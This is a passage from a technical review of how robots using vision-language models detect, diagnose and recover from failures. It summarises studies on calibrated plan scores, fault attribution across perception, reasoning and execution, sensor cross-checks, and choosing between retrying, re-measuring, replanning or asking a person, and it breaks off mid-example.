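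For decisions, the VLM writes a plan and then answers yes or no to whether the plan follows the rules. If it answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.90, the runner-up is "no" with 0.10. The score here is the share of acceptable calibration plans for which the model gave "yes" a confidence of at least 0.10.

Software labeled these plans automatically. It converted each plan into a sequence of states, then used a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever break a logical rule, to check the plan against ten driving rules, such as waiting whenever there is a pedestrian. Model checking can be slow, so the car uses only the score while driving.

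Neither score is quite the probability it is meant to be. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a threshold chosen in advance, but here the new answer determines the threshold. The decision score is also calibrated without any bad plans. If the VLM output yes with a confidence of 0.90 for every plan, good and bad plans would get the same perfect score.

The remedies depend on which score is low:

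- **Low perception score:** the robot turns its camera, switches to another one or waits briefly, then takes a new image. It repeats this until the score reaches 0.7.
- **Low decision score:** the robot doesn't carry out a plan that scores below 0.7. To make such plans rarer, the developers fine-tune the VLM before deployment on plans that passed the model checker, leaving out those based on uncertain images.

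Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned the model on simulated images and tested it on 50 real driving scenes:

| Set-up | Perception score | Decision score | Probability of following the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no second look | 0.842 | 0.279 | – |
| Original model, looking again | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Fine-tuned on all acceptable plans, looking again | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Fine-tuned without uncertain images, looking again | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 |

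Looking again clearly improved perception but barely improved the plans. Nearly all of that improvement came from fine-tuning. Leaving the uncertain images out of training, the step that depends on separating the two uncertainties, added another 2.6 percentage points and roughly halved the standard deviation, from 0.048 to 0.025.

The training changed the model's plan for one scene, in which the instruction was to turn right at the stop sign but the image showed a red light, people crossing and no stop sign. The original model's plan was to watch for the stop sign and turn. The model fine-tuned on all acceptable plans detected that there was no sign, but its plan was to drive forward. The plan from the model trained without uncertain images was to wait for the green light.

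The final model still broke a rule in four of the 50 plans. All four had decision scores below 0.7, so refusing to execute such plans reduced violations from 8% to 0%. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many of the 46 good plans also scored below 0.7 and would have been refused too. In simulation, raising both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the probability of following the rules from 86% to 98%, but it also increased the average number of extra looks from 0.3 to 3.6.

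A robot may need to look again before it can ask a useful question. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a robot arm with a camera on it. A VLM decides whether to move the camera, ask the user or pick an object. When the user wanted medicine but hadn't said which one, the robot first read the packages and could then ask about the medicines by name. It identified the right object in all nine test scenes. Two methods that could ask but not move the camera each succeeded in seven, and failed when the object was out of view. Each method had only one trial per scene, but the user's answers couldn't have shown the robot an object its camera hadn't seen.

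### When a component gives a plausible but false answer

Planners often depend on other software, such as an object detector, that can be wrong without producing an error message. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) calls these silent errors. If a detector labels a tomato as an apple, a planner looking for a tomato may send the robot away from it.

One study gave language models 300 arithmetic problems and a broken calculator whose answers had a wrong digit, the wrong sign or the wrong size. GPT-3.5 could solve 85% of the problems without a calculator but only 23% with the broken one, because it often copied the false result and invented a justification. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. The larger models could usually tell that a result was wrong even when they couldn't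 solve the problem themselves.

The robot test used a simulated household agent with a separate object detector and action planner. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the camera image and the state of the task, and had to accept or reject each component's output. On the planner's actions, their F1 scores were 0.43 and 0.49 without help. Reasoning step by step with a checklist of common faults, such as an object being out of reach, raised the scores to 0.60 and 0.65. On the detector's outputs, the best scores were 0.69 and 0.67. Showing the two models the component's own confidence didn't help much.

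The models also rejected many outputs whose errors didn't affect the task. If the robot needs the tomato, for example, it doesn't matter that the detector missed the bread. A planner that stopped for every such error would waste time, as would one that asked needless questions.

### Can a planner find its own mistakes?

Early evidence suggested that language models are poor at checking their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their answers without outside feedback and sometimes made them worse. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about planning. According to *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), it found that self-criticism could make plans worse and that the improvements came from a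 reliable external checker. In the 2026 study's own tests, even precise outside feedback only occasionally rescued a plan that was almost right.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) found, by contrast, that self-critique improved plans without an external checker. It attributes the earlier failures mainly to models' weak ability to evaluate themselves, and gives them a more specific task. The model goes through the actions one at a time and checks whether each action's preconditions hold, rather than judging the whole plan at once. If the plan is to put the mug in the cabinet while the door is closed, the model should detect that the door has to be open and revise the plan.

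Both sets of results can be right, because a model may miss a mistake in a general review but find it with a detailed procedure. Such a procedure is different from simply reasoning for longer, which made planners less likely to question a faulty instruction in the tests by Yeke and colleagues.

For a robot, checking preconditions also works only if the description of the scene is correct. If a mug has slipped from the gripper but the description still lists it as held, the plan will pass the check. The robot needs evidence from the world to find this kind of error, and it can get some by acting. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) uses such evidence to train a small VLM with two billion parameters. A simulated environment reports progress and execution errors, and the model learns from this feedback to recognize errors and choose a new action. The paper also tests the model in other simulators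 and on a physical robot without retraining it.

Even a correct diagnosis may not change what the robot does. In an experiment in *Spotter* (2026), a perfect detector stopped the robot at a failed grasp. After being told of the failure, a VLM used the camera images to work out what to do differently, and its answer became the robot's new instruction. This worked only slightly better than going back to just before the grasp and letting the policy try again at random. Current policies are worse than language models at revising their behaviour in response to language, and one of those tested, Cosmos Policy, supports only the instructions it was trained on.

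## How can a failure be traced to perception, reasoning or execution?

A failure may show up in a different component from the one that caused it, as when a misjudged distance leads to a bad grasp. Failure modes like those VLA-TuG predicts, such as a dropped object, describe the symptom, not the cause.

### The first decisive error

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a robot arm has to carry out 35 science experiments in a simulated laboratory, such as measuring the stiffness of a spring. The researchers attribute each failed run to its first decisive error, which is the earliest error that the agent doesn't correct and after which the run can no longer succeed. If there are two causes, they choose the earlier one that would have been enough on its own to make the run fail.

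In the spring experiment, the agent has to hang weights on a spring, read a ruler, report the stiffness to within 2% and put everything back. An invented run might contain three errors:

| Order | Error | Did the agent correct it? | Enough on its own for failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drops a weight | Yes | No |
| 2 | Reads 12.4 cm as 14.2 cm | No | Yes, the stiffness is wrong |
| 3 | Knocks over a weight while putting it back | No | Yes, the bench is untidy |

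The first decisive error is the misreading, so this is a perceptual failure, even though the fallen weight is the most visible problem at the end. If the agent had misread the ruler only slightly and the stiffness had stayed within 2%, the fallen weight would be the first decisive error, and this would be an execution failure.

By this rule, errors in physical action were the most common cause of failure for all seven agents tested, accounting for 62 to 80% of their failed runs. Observation errors, such as misread digits, accounted for 8 to 23%, and errors in working out the result accounted for at most 25%.

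An experiment on five of the tasks supports these labels. When software carried out every operation that the agent ordered, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 20% to 90%. Two weaker agents, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, rose from 0% to 80% and 70% respectively. When the agents were given a written method and the formulas but still had to move the arm themselves, their success rates did not change.

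The same experiment shows a weakness of counting first errors. Once the operations worked, some agents took readings from an out-of-focus image or ignored heat loss. These errors hadn't appeared earlier because the runs failed before the agents could make them. A small share of perceptual errors doesn't mean that perception would be reliable if the arm worked.

### Correcting one output and running again

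To decide whether an error was decisive, we need to know whether the attempt would have succeeded without it. In a simulator, researchers can test this directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, do so for agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes. Their software, CanTest, checks four capabilities separately:

| Capability | Reference for the check |
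|---|---|
| Perception | Objects and positions from an image-annotation model |
| Memory | A record of what was visible earlier on the route |
| Planning | A near-optimal route from a program that has the whole map |
| Decision | The next movement in the agent's own plan |

When an output differs too much from its reference, CanTest replaces only that output with the reference and lets the agent continue. If the agent then reaches its destination, the error was a cause of the failure. If several errors meet this condition, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest.

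Suppose an agent fails to go through a green door, and the checks find four errors:

| Step | Error | Result after correcting only this error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perception: misses a lamp | Failure |
| 12 | Perception: labels the green door as a window | Success |
| 13 | Planning: chooses a route past the door | Success |
| 20 | Decision: turns left instead of right | Failure |

The agent failed because it mislabelled the door at step 12, which is a perceptual error. Correcting its route at step 13 also makes the run succeed, but the agent chose that route because of the wrong label. It had missed a lamp earlier, but that did not affect the outcome.

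This procedure can fail when two independent errors are each enough to ruin the attempt. In the spring experiment, correcting the misreading wouldn't save the run if the agent then knocked over the weight again, and picking up the weight wouldn't correct the reading. The procedure would therefore find no cause, whereas the rule in *EmbodiedLab* would select the misreading.

To check their references, Chen and colleagues used them to repair failures of three navigation agents. The references usually worked, repairing 81 to 86% of failures attributed to perception or memory, 86 to 90% of those attributed to planning and 95 to 97% of those attributed to decisions. But the rates should be close to 100%, because CanTest attributes a failure to an error only if correcting that error has already led to success. The paper doesn't explain why they are lower. One possible reason is that agents behave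 differently when they repeat a run.

CanTest is more useful to developers than to a robot at work. It needs a simulator, a full map and reliable labels for the scene, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that moving it to the physical world would be difficult. It is designed to search for failures of all four kinds, so its totals don't show how common each is in ordinary use.

### From single skills to whole tasks

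*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that moves around simulated kitchens. Its VLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at single manipulation skills. When a planner combined such skills into 20 longer tasks, the robot completed only 19 of 100 attempts.

Some of this drop is expected because each added skill is another chance to fail. If seven skills each work 80% of the time and fail independently, all seven work in only 21% of attempts (0.8⁷). The tasks had between 2 and 15 subtasks, so a large drop was likely even without any new kind of problem, although retries could have made it smaller.

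Wang and colleagues attributed each of the 81 failures to the earliest error that the robot didn't recover from and that prevented it from finishing. An error counted as recovered if the robot completed the affected subtask within its next three replanning attempts. For example, if the robot misses a grasp, tries again successfully and later puts the object in the wrong place, the cause is the placement. These were the results:

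| Stage | Failures | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 17 | 21.0% | Chooses the wrong target or loses track of what it has done |
| Navigation and base position | 21 | 25.9% | Stops where the arm can't work properly |
| Manipulation | 43 | 53.1% | Misses a grasp |

Nearly half of the failures therefore began outside the manipulation skills that the 80% measured. But these categories sort failures by stage of the task, which doesn't always match the type of error. In some manipulation failures, the robot misjudged where the target was, which is a perceptual error. A bad parking position could come from a misjudged distance or from a plan that ignored the arm's reach.

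To produce the labels, OpenAI's coding agent Codex diagnosed each failure three times, and people checked its diagnoses against videos, planner records and simulator data. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 randomly sampled failures. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86. This is high, but if the reviewers all started from Codex's diagnoses, that may partly explain why they agreed.

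Targeted fixes give better evidence that the labels were useful. Wang and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and added aids for the problems they had found, such as a memory of earlier images and a check that the target was within reach. Success rose from 19% to 47% on the original attempts and from 18% to 49% on new kitchen layouts. Failures from poor approaches and base positions fell from 11 to 1, and failures from misaligned or empty grasps fell from 10 to 3. Most of the remaining failures, such as dropping an object on the way, came later in the task.

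### Comparing modules with one another

A robot at work may have several sources of information about the same thing, though it has no reviewer and no record of the true scene. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses disagreements between such sources to find the faulty one. It represents the possible faults and the comparisons that involve them as a network called a diagnostic graph.

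Suppose a car detects obstacles with a camera, a lidar and a radar, and its software compares each pair. If at most one sensor is wrong, the pattern of disagreements identifies it:

| Faulty sensor | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

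The simplest version of the method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the disagreements. With f = 1 for a faulty sensor and f = 0 for a working one, the problem is:

minimize f_camera + f_lidar + f_radar

so that f_i + f_j ≥ 1 for every pair (i, j) that disagrees

If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, a camera fault alone explains both disagreements, with a total of 1. The other explanation, that the lidar and the radar are both wrong, has a total of 2, so the method identifies the camera as the faulty sensor.

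With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which. With three, the method can still identify the wrong sensor if two fail together. If the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects, the readings disagree in the same way as they would if the radar were at fault, so the method would wrongly identify the radar as faulty. If all three disagree, at least two must be faulty, but any two could be the faulty ones.

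Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if the comparisons always identify every fault as long as there are no more than κ of them. For N possible faults, one condition is:

κ ≤ (N − 1)/2

If each sensor has one possible fault, a robot can identify one fault with three sensors, up to two with five, and up to three with seven, provided it makes enough comparisons between them. This is guaranteed only if a comparison always reveals a fault when exactly one of the two sensors is wrong.

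Because real comparisons are sometimes wrong, the researchers also built a probabilistic version. It learns from examples how reliable each comparison is, then finds the most likely combination of faults, or no fault if the disagreement looks like a false alarm.

They tested both versions on Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, in a driving simulator. The software compared four lists of obstacles, from the camera, the lidar, the radar and the module that combines them. For each pair, it checked for missing or phantom obstacles, wrong positions and wrong types, which made 18 comparisons. The test scenes included an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys in the road. The table shows how often each method labelled individual faults correctly and how often it was right about whether there was any fault at all:

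| Method | Individual faults | Any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Suspect the less reliable source | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Suspect both sources | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic graph was best at identifying faults, but only by about one percentage point over a fixed ranking of the sources by reliability. It was worse at detecting that something was wrong than simply treating every disagreement as a fault. The accuracy figures make identification look easier than it is, because most possible faults are absent at any moment. About 85% of the faults the graph reported were real, but it found only about 67% of all the faults that occurred.

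In another test, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.19 seconds before the car hit the deer. The car would have needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. But for a few metres between that warning and the collision, the deer was outside the radar's view, and the camera and lidar both missed it. Their outputs matched, both indicating a clear road, so the alarm stopped.

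A robot arm could use the same method to compare, for example, estimates of the mug's position from a head camera and a wrist camera. It would need a third source to tell which estimate was wrong.

### Acting to find the fault

When the available data fit several faults, the robot can sometimes take an action to tell them apart. Thierauf and Scheutz demonstrate this in *Self-Debugging Robots* on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, a depth camera on its head and a lidar in its base. Their software uses a graph that links checks, such as whether the wheels follow commands, to the robot's components and then to possible faults. If a check fails, the robot looks for actions that would let it run other checks.

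In the first demonstration, an object covered the head camera, so the robot's navigation software registered obstacles everywhere. The wheels followed their commands, but the robot made no progress towards its goal. It then narrowed down the cause:

| Action | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the gripper in front of the camera | The camera doesn't detect it | Problem with the camera or the arm |
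| Hold the gripper in front of the lidar | The lidar detects it | The arm works, so the camera is broken or covered |
| Sweep the arm across the camera | Navigation works again | The camera was covered |

No available test could distinguish a broken camera from a covered one. The robot could not repair a camera but could remove an obstruction, so it tried that, and the attempt also served as the final test.

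To choose a test, the software looks for one that involves about half of the suspected faults. If exactly one of eight equally likely faults is real, three tests that each halve the list are enough to find it (8 → 4 → 2 → 1), while testing the faults one at a time could take seven. This calculation depends on the tests being reliable, and Thierauf and Scheutz don't consider tests that give wrong results or faults that come and go.

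The other demonstrations covered a blocked lidar, a damaged wheel drive combined with a blocked camera, and an emergency stop that cut power to the motors. In the last case, every test that required movement failed, and the robot called for a person.

These four demonstrations show that the idea can work, but the researchers report no success rates. They also built most of the graph by hand, including its ten possible faults, and gave the robot suitable remedies in advance. The robot can't correctly identify a fault that isn't in the graph. Testing can also be risky, since a robot carrying hot soup could spill it by moving its arm to check its sensors.

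### Causes that the sensors can't separate

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, measured how much each of a robot's sensors reveals about the cause of a failure. In their simulated task, one arm turns a key while the other pushes a door. The door opens only if the push is strong enough while the key is turned, and the required force changes from one attempt to the next. The simulator records why each attempt failed, so nobody has to judge the cause from a video.

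For each sensor, the researchers trained a simple probe to distinguish failures of timing from pushes that were too weak. A separate probe had to distinguish a key that slipped out of the lock from a weak push. These are the AUROCs:

| Source | Key hand late | Push hand late | Key slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist torque, key hand | 1.000 | 0.753 | 0.972 |
| Wrist force, push hand | 0.398 | 0.966 | 0.519 |
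| Joint positions and velocities, both arms | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.959 |
| Images from three cameras | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.902 |

A sensor on one hand detects that hand's delay well, but identifying either delay reliably requires data from both arms. If the hand turning the key is late, the push doesn't change, so the force sensor on the other hand gives readings like those of a weak push. A robot that relied on this sensor would push harder when it should have turned the key earlier.

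In 119 attempts, the hands were out of step and the push was also too weak. When the key hand was late, no sensor could reliably distinguish these attempts from simple timing failures, because the force the door needed can't be determined from the data. Even with a better VLM or probe, the robot has to try again to find out whether its push was also too weak.

These cases also show the limits of attributing a failure to a single cause. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in 3 of the 119 attempts, and pushing harder alone never did. Doing both opened it in 81. Including the failures with one cause, there were 386 attempts in which the robot made the right movements but with the wrong timing or force. The researchers replayed them with several repair strategies:

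| Strategy | Repaired at first try | Repaired within two tries | Attempts with a harder push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one cause and correct it | 206 | 211 | 261 |
| Correct the likely cause, then both | 200 | 297 | 323 |
| Correct the true cause or causes | 289 | 297 | 312 |
| Correct both immediately | 297 | 297 | 386 |

Trying both corrections after the first one failed was eventually as successful as knowing the true cause. But applying both immediately worked just as well without diagnosis and needed only one try. In this experiment, diagnosis reduced unnecessary force but didn't increase the number of doors opened. Diagnosis would matter more if pushing too hard could break the door.

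### Can a model's stated cause be trusted?

A VLM can give a plausible cause for almost any failure. Bonin and colleagues tested whether the causes stated by the VLM Qwen3-VL 8B match the information in its activations. They showed the model two images from each attempt and asked, in three different ways, whether each hand had acted too late. They used the model's relative probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its score.

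A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished a late key hand from a weak push with an AUROC of 0.987, and a late push hand from a weak push with an AUROC of 0.984. The model's own answers were usually much less accurate and varied with the wording of the question. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.976 for the key hand (median 0.497) and from 0.368 to 0.973 for the push hand (median 0.604). To choose the best wording, a developer would have to test the alternatives on failures with known causes.

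The model's answers and the probe use different parts of the activations. Both scores are weighted sums of the same activations, but the two sets of weights were no more similar than random ones. A simple probe could therefore extract information about the late hand that the model's answer didn't use in the same way.

When the model was shown a successful attempt at the same door before answering, the median AUROC of its answers rose to 0.971 for the key hand and 0.793 for the push hand. This improvement is easy to get if the robot has already done the task successfully. Its improved answers still didn't depend on the signal that the probe used, since removing that signal from the layer where it was clearest barely changed them.

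The probe had an advantage because it was the only method that learned from labelled failures. Its result also doesn't show that the model had worked out which hand was late, because the images came from fixed moments in a scripted sequence, when a late hand was in a different place. When Bonin and colleagues made the arms start at random times, the scores of probes on the joint data, the commands and the camera images all fell to 0.65 or below. They didn't report this test for the VLM's activations, which may also have reflected the arms' position more than their timing.

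A robot's stated cause for a failure is more credible if other data support it. In the original experiment, a probe using only 108 numbers describing the joints distinguished timing failures from weak pushes with an AUROC of 0.986, whichever hand was late. The VLM's answers scored 0.501 and required far more computation.

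## What should the robot do once it suspects an error?

After an alarm, a robot has several options besides stopping. Each can repair some errors but not others:

| Response | What it can repair | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | A false belief about the scene | The new image is misleading in the same way |
| Retry | A slip or other bad luck | The belief or the movement was wrong and hasn't changed |
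| Undo earlier steps | Actions based on a false belief or a bad plan | A step is irreversible |
| Replan | A reasoning error, or a change in the scene | The planner still has a false description of the scene |
| Adjust the movement | An execution error in progress | The arm is heading for the wrong object |
| Ask a person | Errors the robot can't diagnose or repair | Nobody is available in time |
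| Stop | Nothing, but it can limit the damage | Stopping is itself dangerous |

The robot usually has to choose a response before it knows the cause, so it must weigh the downsides of each option against the chance that it will work.

### Why trying again often isn't enough

Retrying works well when success depends partly on chance. If a grasp succeeds 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of success within two attempts is 91%. But if the robot's estimate of the mug's position is two centimetres too far to the left, the next attempt will aim at the same wrong place, and retrying is unlikely to help until that estimate changes.

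*AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies false beliefs in a simulated pouring task. The robot measures how full several cups are and pours into the least full one. If someone secretly adds water to that cup, the robot can carry out its plan perfectly and still pour into the wrong one. In 4,900 episodes of a simplified version of the task, blind retrying succeeded 25% of the time, and undoing actions without measuring again succeeded 20% of the time. AquaMend, which can measure again before deciding what to undo, succeeded 99.9% of the time. The researchers built this test around false beliefs, so retrying would probably do better on ordinary slips.

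Retrying can also fail when the policy keeps producing the same ineffective movement. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot that makes pour-over coffee. After failures at two filter-handling steps, the policy's own retries succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With an added network that changed the movement based on what the robot had already done, the retries succeeded in 94 and 82 trials, respectively.

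### Looking again or undoing

AquaMend represents the task as a graph of measurements, beliefs and actions, with arrows showing what depends on what. Part of the graph for the pouring task might be:

measure the cups → "cup 3 is the least full" → move the jug to cup 3 → pour

The robot can follow the arrows back from the belief to find measurements it could repeat, and forward to find completed actions it may have to undo if the belief is wrong. Picking up the jug doesn't depend on which cup is the least full, so the robot can keep holding the jug. It can cancel actions it hasn't started without having to undo anything.

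The software sorts suspected faults into four categories:

- **Own error:** the robot measured or interpreted something incorrectly. The same sensor may repeat the mistake, so the software looks for a different kind of sensor.
- **Outside change:** the measurement was right, but someone has since added water or swapped the cups.
- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't settle the cause, so the software acts cautiously.
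- **False alarm:** nothing relevant to the task is wrong. Researchers use this category mainly for scoring.

The robot isn't told the true category, so the software estimates how likely each possible change or sensor fault is. In one test, when the software treated every fault as an outside change, its success rate fell only from 90.1% to 90.0%. Without repeated measurements, it fell to 21.3%.

To choose a response, AquaMend compares expected costs. Let q be the probability that the belief is wrong, r the cost of looking again, B the cost of undoing and L the harm from leaving the error uncorrected:

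- Carry on: qL
- Undo at once: B
- Look first: r + q × min(B, L)

When the robot looks first, it always pays for the look. It pays for undoing, or accepts the harm if that is cheaper, only if the belief turns out to be wrong. If undoing costs no more than the harm, looking first is better than undoing at once when:

r < (1 − q)B

The right-hand side is the expected saving from not undoing correct work. Suppose a look costs 5 seconds and undoing costs 40. Leaving the error uncorrected counts as 80 seconds, which is the penalty for choosing the wrong cup in the main AquaMend experiment. The expected costs in seconds are then:

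| Chance of an error | Carry on | Look first | Undo at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 40 |
| 70% | 56 | 33 | 40 |
| 90% | 72 | 41 | 40 |

The robot should look first when the chance of an error is between 12.5% and 87.5%, for example at 70%. At 90%, it should undo at once, because looking would probably just confirm the error. If undoing is worse than the harm it would prevent, looking is a waste of time, because the robot should carry on regardless of what it finds.

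This rule depends on strict assumptions. Errors in the beliefs must be independent, and the actions that depend on those beliefs must not overlap or share costs. Each look must reveal the truth without changing the situation. A second photo of a mirror from the same position would break this last assumption.

The assumption of independence fails in the pouring task because swapping two cups makes several beliefs wrong at once. For such cases, AquaMend estimates how much each possible measurement would reduce the expected loss of a final decision made right after it. It takes the most useful measurement, updates its probabilities and repeats until no measurement would help enough to justify taking it.

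A robot that plans only one measurement ahead can give up too early. In one test, exactly one of several beliefs was wrong, and finding it could take several measurements. With four to six beliefs to check, AquaMend never corrected the error, because no single measurement seemed worthwhile. A program that planned the whole sequence of measurements always found the error, though with six beliefs this reduced the expected cost only from 4.00 to 3.75.

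### How well AquaMend works

The main experiment used 32 simulated scenarios, with eight each for swapped cups, added water, sensor errors and false alarms. The loss combines the time spent measuring, undoing and continuing with penalties for uncorrected errors:

| Method | Recovered | Average loss (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| AquaMend | 28 of 32 | 71.4 |
| Decision-theoretic troubleshooting | 25 of 32 | 72.1 |
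| AquaMend without extra measurements | 21 of 32 | 84.3 |
| Full restart | 24 of 32 | 91.0 |

AquaMend's loss was 21.6% lower than that of restarting. Its loss was only slightly lower than that of decision-theoretic troubleshooting, a method from the 1990s that also weighs observations against repairs, and the difference was not statistically significant. AquaMend spent much less time undoing actions than the older method (2.8 seconds versus 14.4), but it spent longer continuing the task and received larger penalties for uncorrected errors.

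The difference from the version without extra measurements wasn't significant either, although the simplified tests showed a large effect. The main experiment therefore supports responding selectively over restarting every time, but it doesn't show that AquaMend selects responses better than the classical method does. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested AquaMend on a physical robot.

### Getting new information from a second look

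A second look should provide evidence that the first one lacked. An object can be between the gripper's fingers but still loosely held, for example, so the coffee robot's software can check whether the object moves with the hand and compare this with the gripper's sensor readings. If the evidence contradicts the expected result, the software triggers a correction. If something blocks the view, it triggers another observation, up to a limit, because treating "unknown" as "no" would lead it to correct grasps that were fine.

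The policy can also change how it processes the images. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCALE* that reconsidering the action isn't enough when the scene is ambiguous, because the policy's representation of the image stays the same. Their method adjusts both how the policy processes the images and how it acts.

### Correcting the movement

If the plan is sound but the arm is slightly off course, a small adjustment may be enough. Steering changes a policy's behaviour while it runs, for example by modifying its internal activations, and can produce movements that a new instruction can't. Some steering methods are always on, and others act at moments a person chose in advance.

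Podolinsky and colleagues instead use the alarm from their probe, VLA-TuG, to decide when to steer, and intend its predicted failure mode to guide the correction. They report that this combination can raise success rates in real-robot demonstrations. But a systematic evaluation would also have to count the good movements that steering spoils after a false alarm, and these demonstrations are not such an evaluation. The probe's top failure-mode prediction was usually wrong on new tasks, so a correction based on it could often address the wrong problem.

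If the camera image suddenly gets worse during a movement, the robot can also adjust its policy using actions it predicted before the disruption. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. Suppose the policy predicts eight actions from a clear image and the robot executes four before glare hits the camera. The software then updates the policy so that its new predictions for the remaining four actions move closer to the original ones. On a real robot, this raised average task progress from 0.49 to 0.61.

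The consistency test STAC compares the same overlapping actions to detect failures, whereas this method uses them to correct the policy. The correction depends on the earlier plan still being right. If someone moves the mug during the glare, the old actions will lead the arm to the wrong place.

In the coffee task, a correction may have to reverse the current movement. The filter hangs from a ring that should rest on the rim of the cup. If one edge of the ring slips below the rim, pushing down may wedge it. A VLM reviews what happened and writes an instruction to lift the ring, align it and lower it again. A small network combines this instruction with the positions of the objects, the movements so far and the policy's new proposal, then changes the activations from which the policy generates its actions.

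The tests of the two filter steps used a simpler version of this network that relied on the robot's recent history. On 100 simulated household tasks, the full system raised the rate of complete success from 40.6% to 45.4%. This gain is much smaller than those at the filter steps, perhaps partly because a local repair doesn't always save the task. For example, a robot may pick up an object it dropped but hold it at an angle that makes it impossible to put down properly.

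### Replanning from a diagnosis

If the planner chose the wrong step or missed a precondition, adjusting the movement won't help. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to analyse failures and suggest new strategies. Three of its four stages run during the task, and the last reviews the attempt afterwards. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, it did 11.5% better than the same approach without recovery and 19% better than the strongest earlier model. The comparison without recovery doesn't show how much of the gain came from the analysis and how much from having another chance.

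Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, tested more directly whether a diagnosis helps. They kept the planner and its images the same and changed only the feedback it received after a failure. Telling the planner again that the action had failed helped little. Naming the cause raised the success rates of three VLMs from 22% to 28%, from 20% to 27% and from 20% to 24%. If a robot can't put a mug in a cabinet, for example, "the door is closed" is more useful feedback than "placing the mug failed".

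They then trained a VLM, Embodied-Corrector, to produce such feedback. To create training examples, their software copied a successful simulated attempt, changed one thing at the start of a subtask, such as the grasp height, and ran the subtask again. It kept only failures that were visible in the evidence and that the robot could still repair. For each one, the VLM learned to produce four outputs:

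1. Whether the subtask succeeded.
2. What caused a failure.
3. Whether to repeat the subtask or move on.
4. How to carry out the next attempt.

If the VLM learned to plan only from correct diagnoses, it might plan badly from its own mistaken ones. The researchers therefore compare the probability of each word in the plan under the model's own diagnosis and under the correct one:

training signal = probability with the correct diagnosis − probability with the model's own diagnosis

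Suppose the door is closed but the model attributes the failure to a bad grasp. The word "open" might have a probability of 0.6 after the correct diagnosis and 0.1 after the model's own. The signal is the difference, +0.5, so training makes "open" more likely even after the mistaken diagnosis. The model thus learns to produce a useful plan when its diagnosis is wrong.

The cause a model gives for a failure is often wrong. On new simulated failures, the trained vision-language model judged success or failure correctly about 80% of the time, but identified the cause in only 58% of navigation cases and 55% of manipulation cases. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 40% of navigation cases and 43% of manipulation cases.

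On a real arm, Embodied-Corrector raised average success across five tabletop tasks from 45% to 62% with the VLA π0.5 and from 51% to 70% with another VLA. Each average covers 100 attempts, and success rose on every task. The system also broke each task into short instructions, so the improvement may not come from the diagnoses alone.

In simulation, π0.5's success rate on complex tasks rose from 7.1% to 12.5% when the tasks were familiar and from 1.2% to 7.3% when they were new. But the robot did worse on simple tasks, where the original instruction was already close to those in the VLA's training data and rewording it could only add confusion.

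In another test, GPT-5.5 wrote the robot's control code and different models provided the corrections. Pan and colleagues report that Embodied-Corrector, their VLM trained for diagnosis, averaged 68.9% across ten conditions, 13.9 percentage points higher than the untrained version. GPT-5.5 averaged 65.2% when correcting its own work, so the special training added much less when a strong general-purpose model was already available.

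### When to call a person

The planner KnowNo asks a person to choose between options before it acts. After a failure, the robot also has to decide which part of its work the person should check. *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026) weighs the uncertainty of the robot's modules against the burden of helping on the person.

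The most likely fault isn't always the best one to ask about first. Suppose a robot has failed to pick up a mug. There is a 40% chance that it has misidentified the mug and a 60% chance that it has chosen a bad grasp. A person can point out the mug in 10 seconds or guide the arm through a grasp in 60 seconds. If exactly one of these is wrong and the person's help repairs it, the expected times are:

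- Ask about the mug first: 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 seconds
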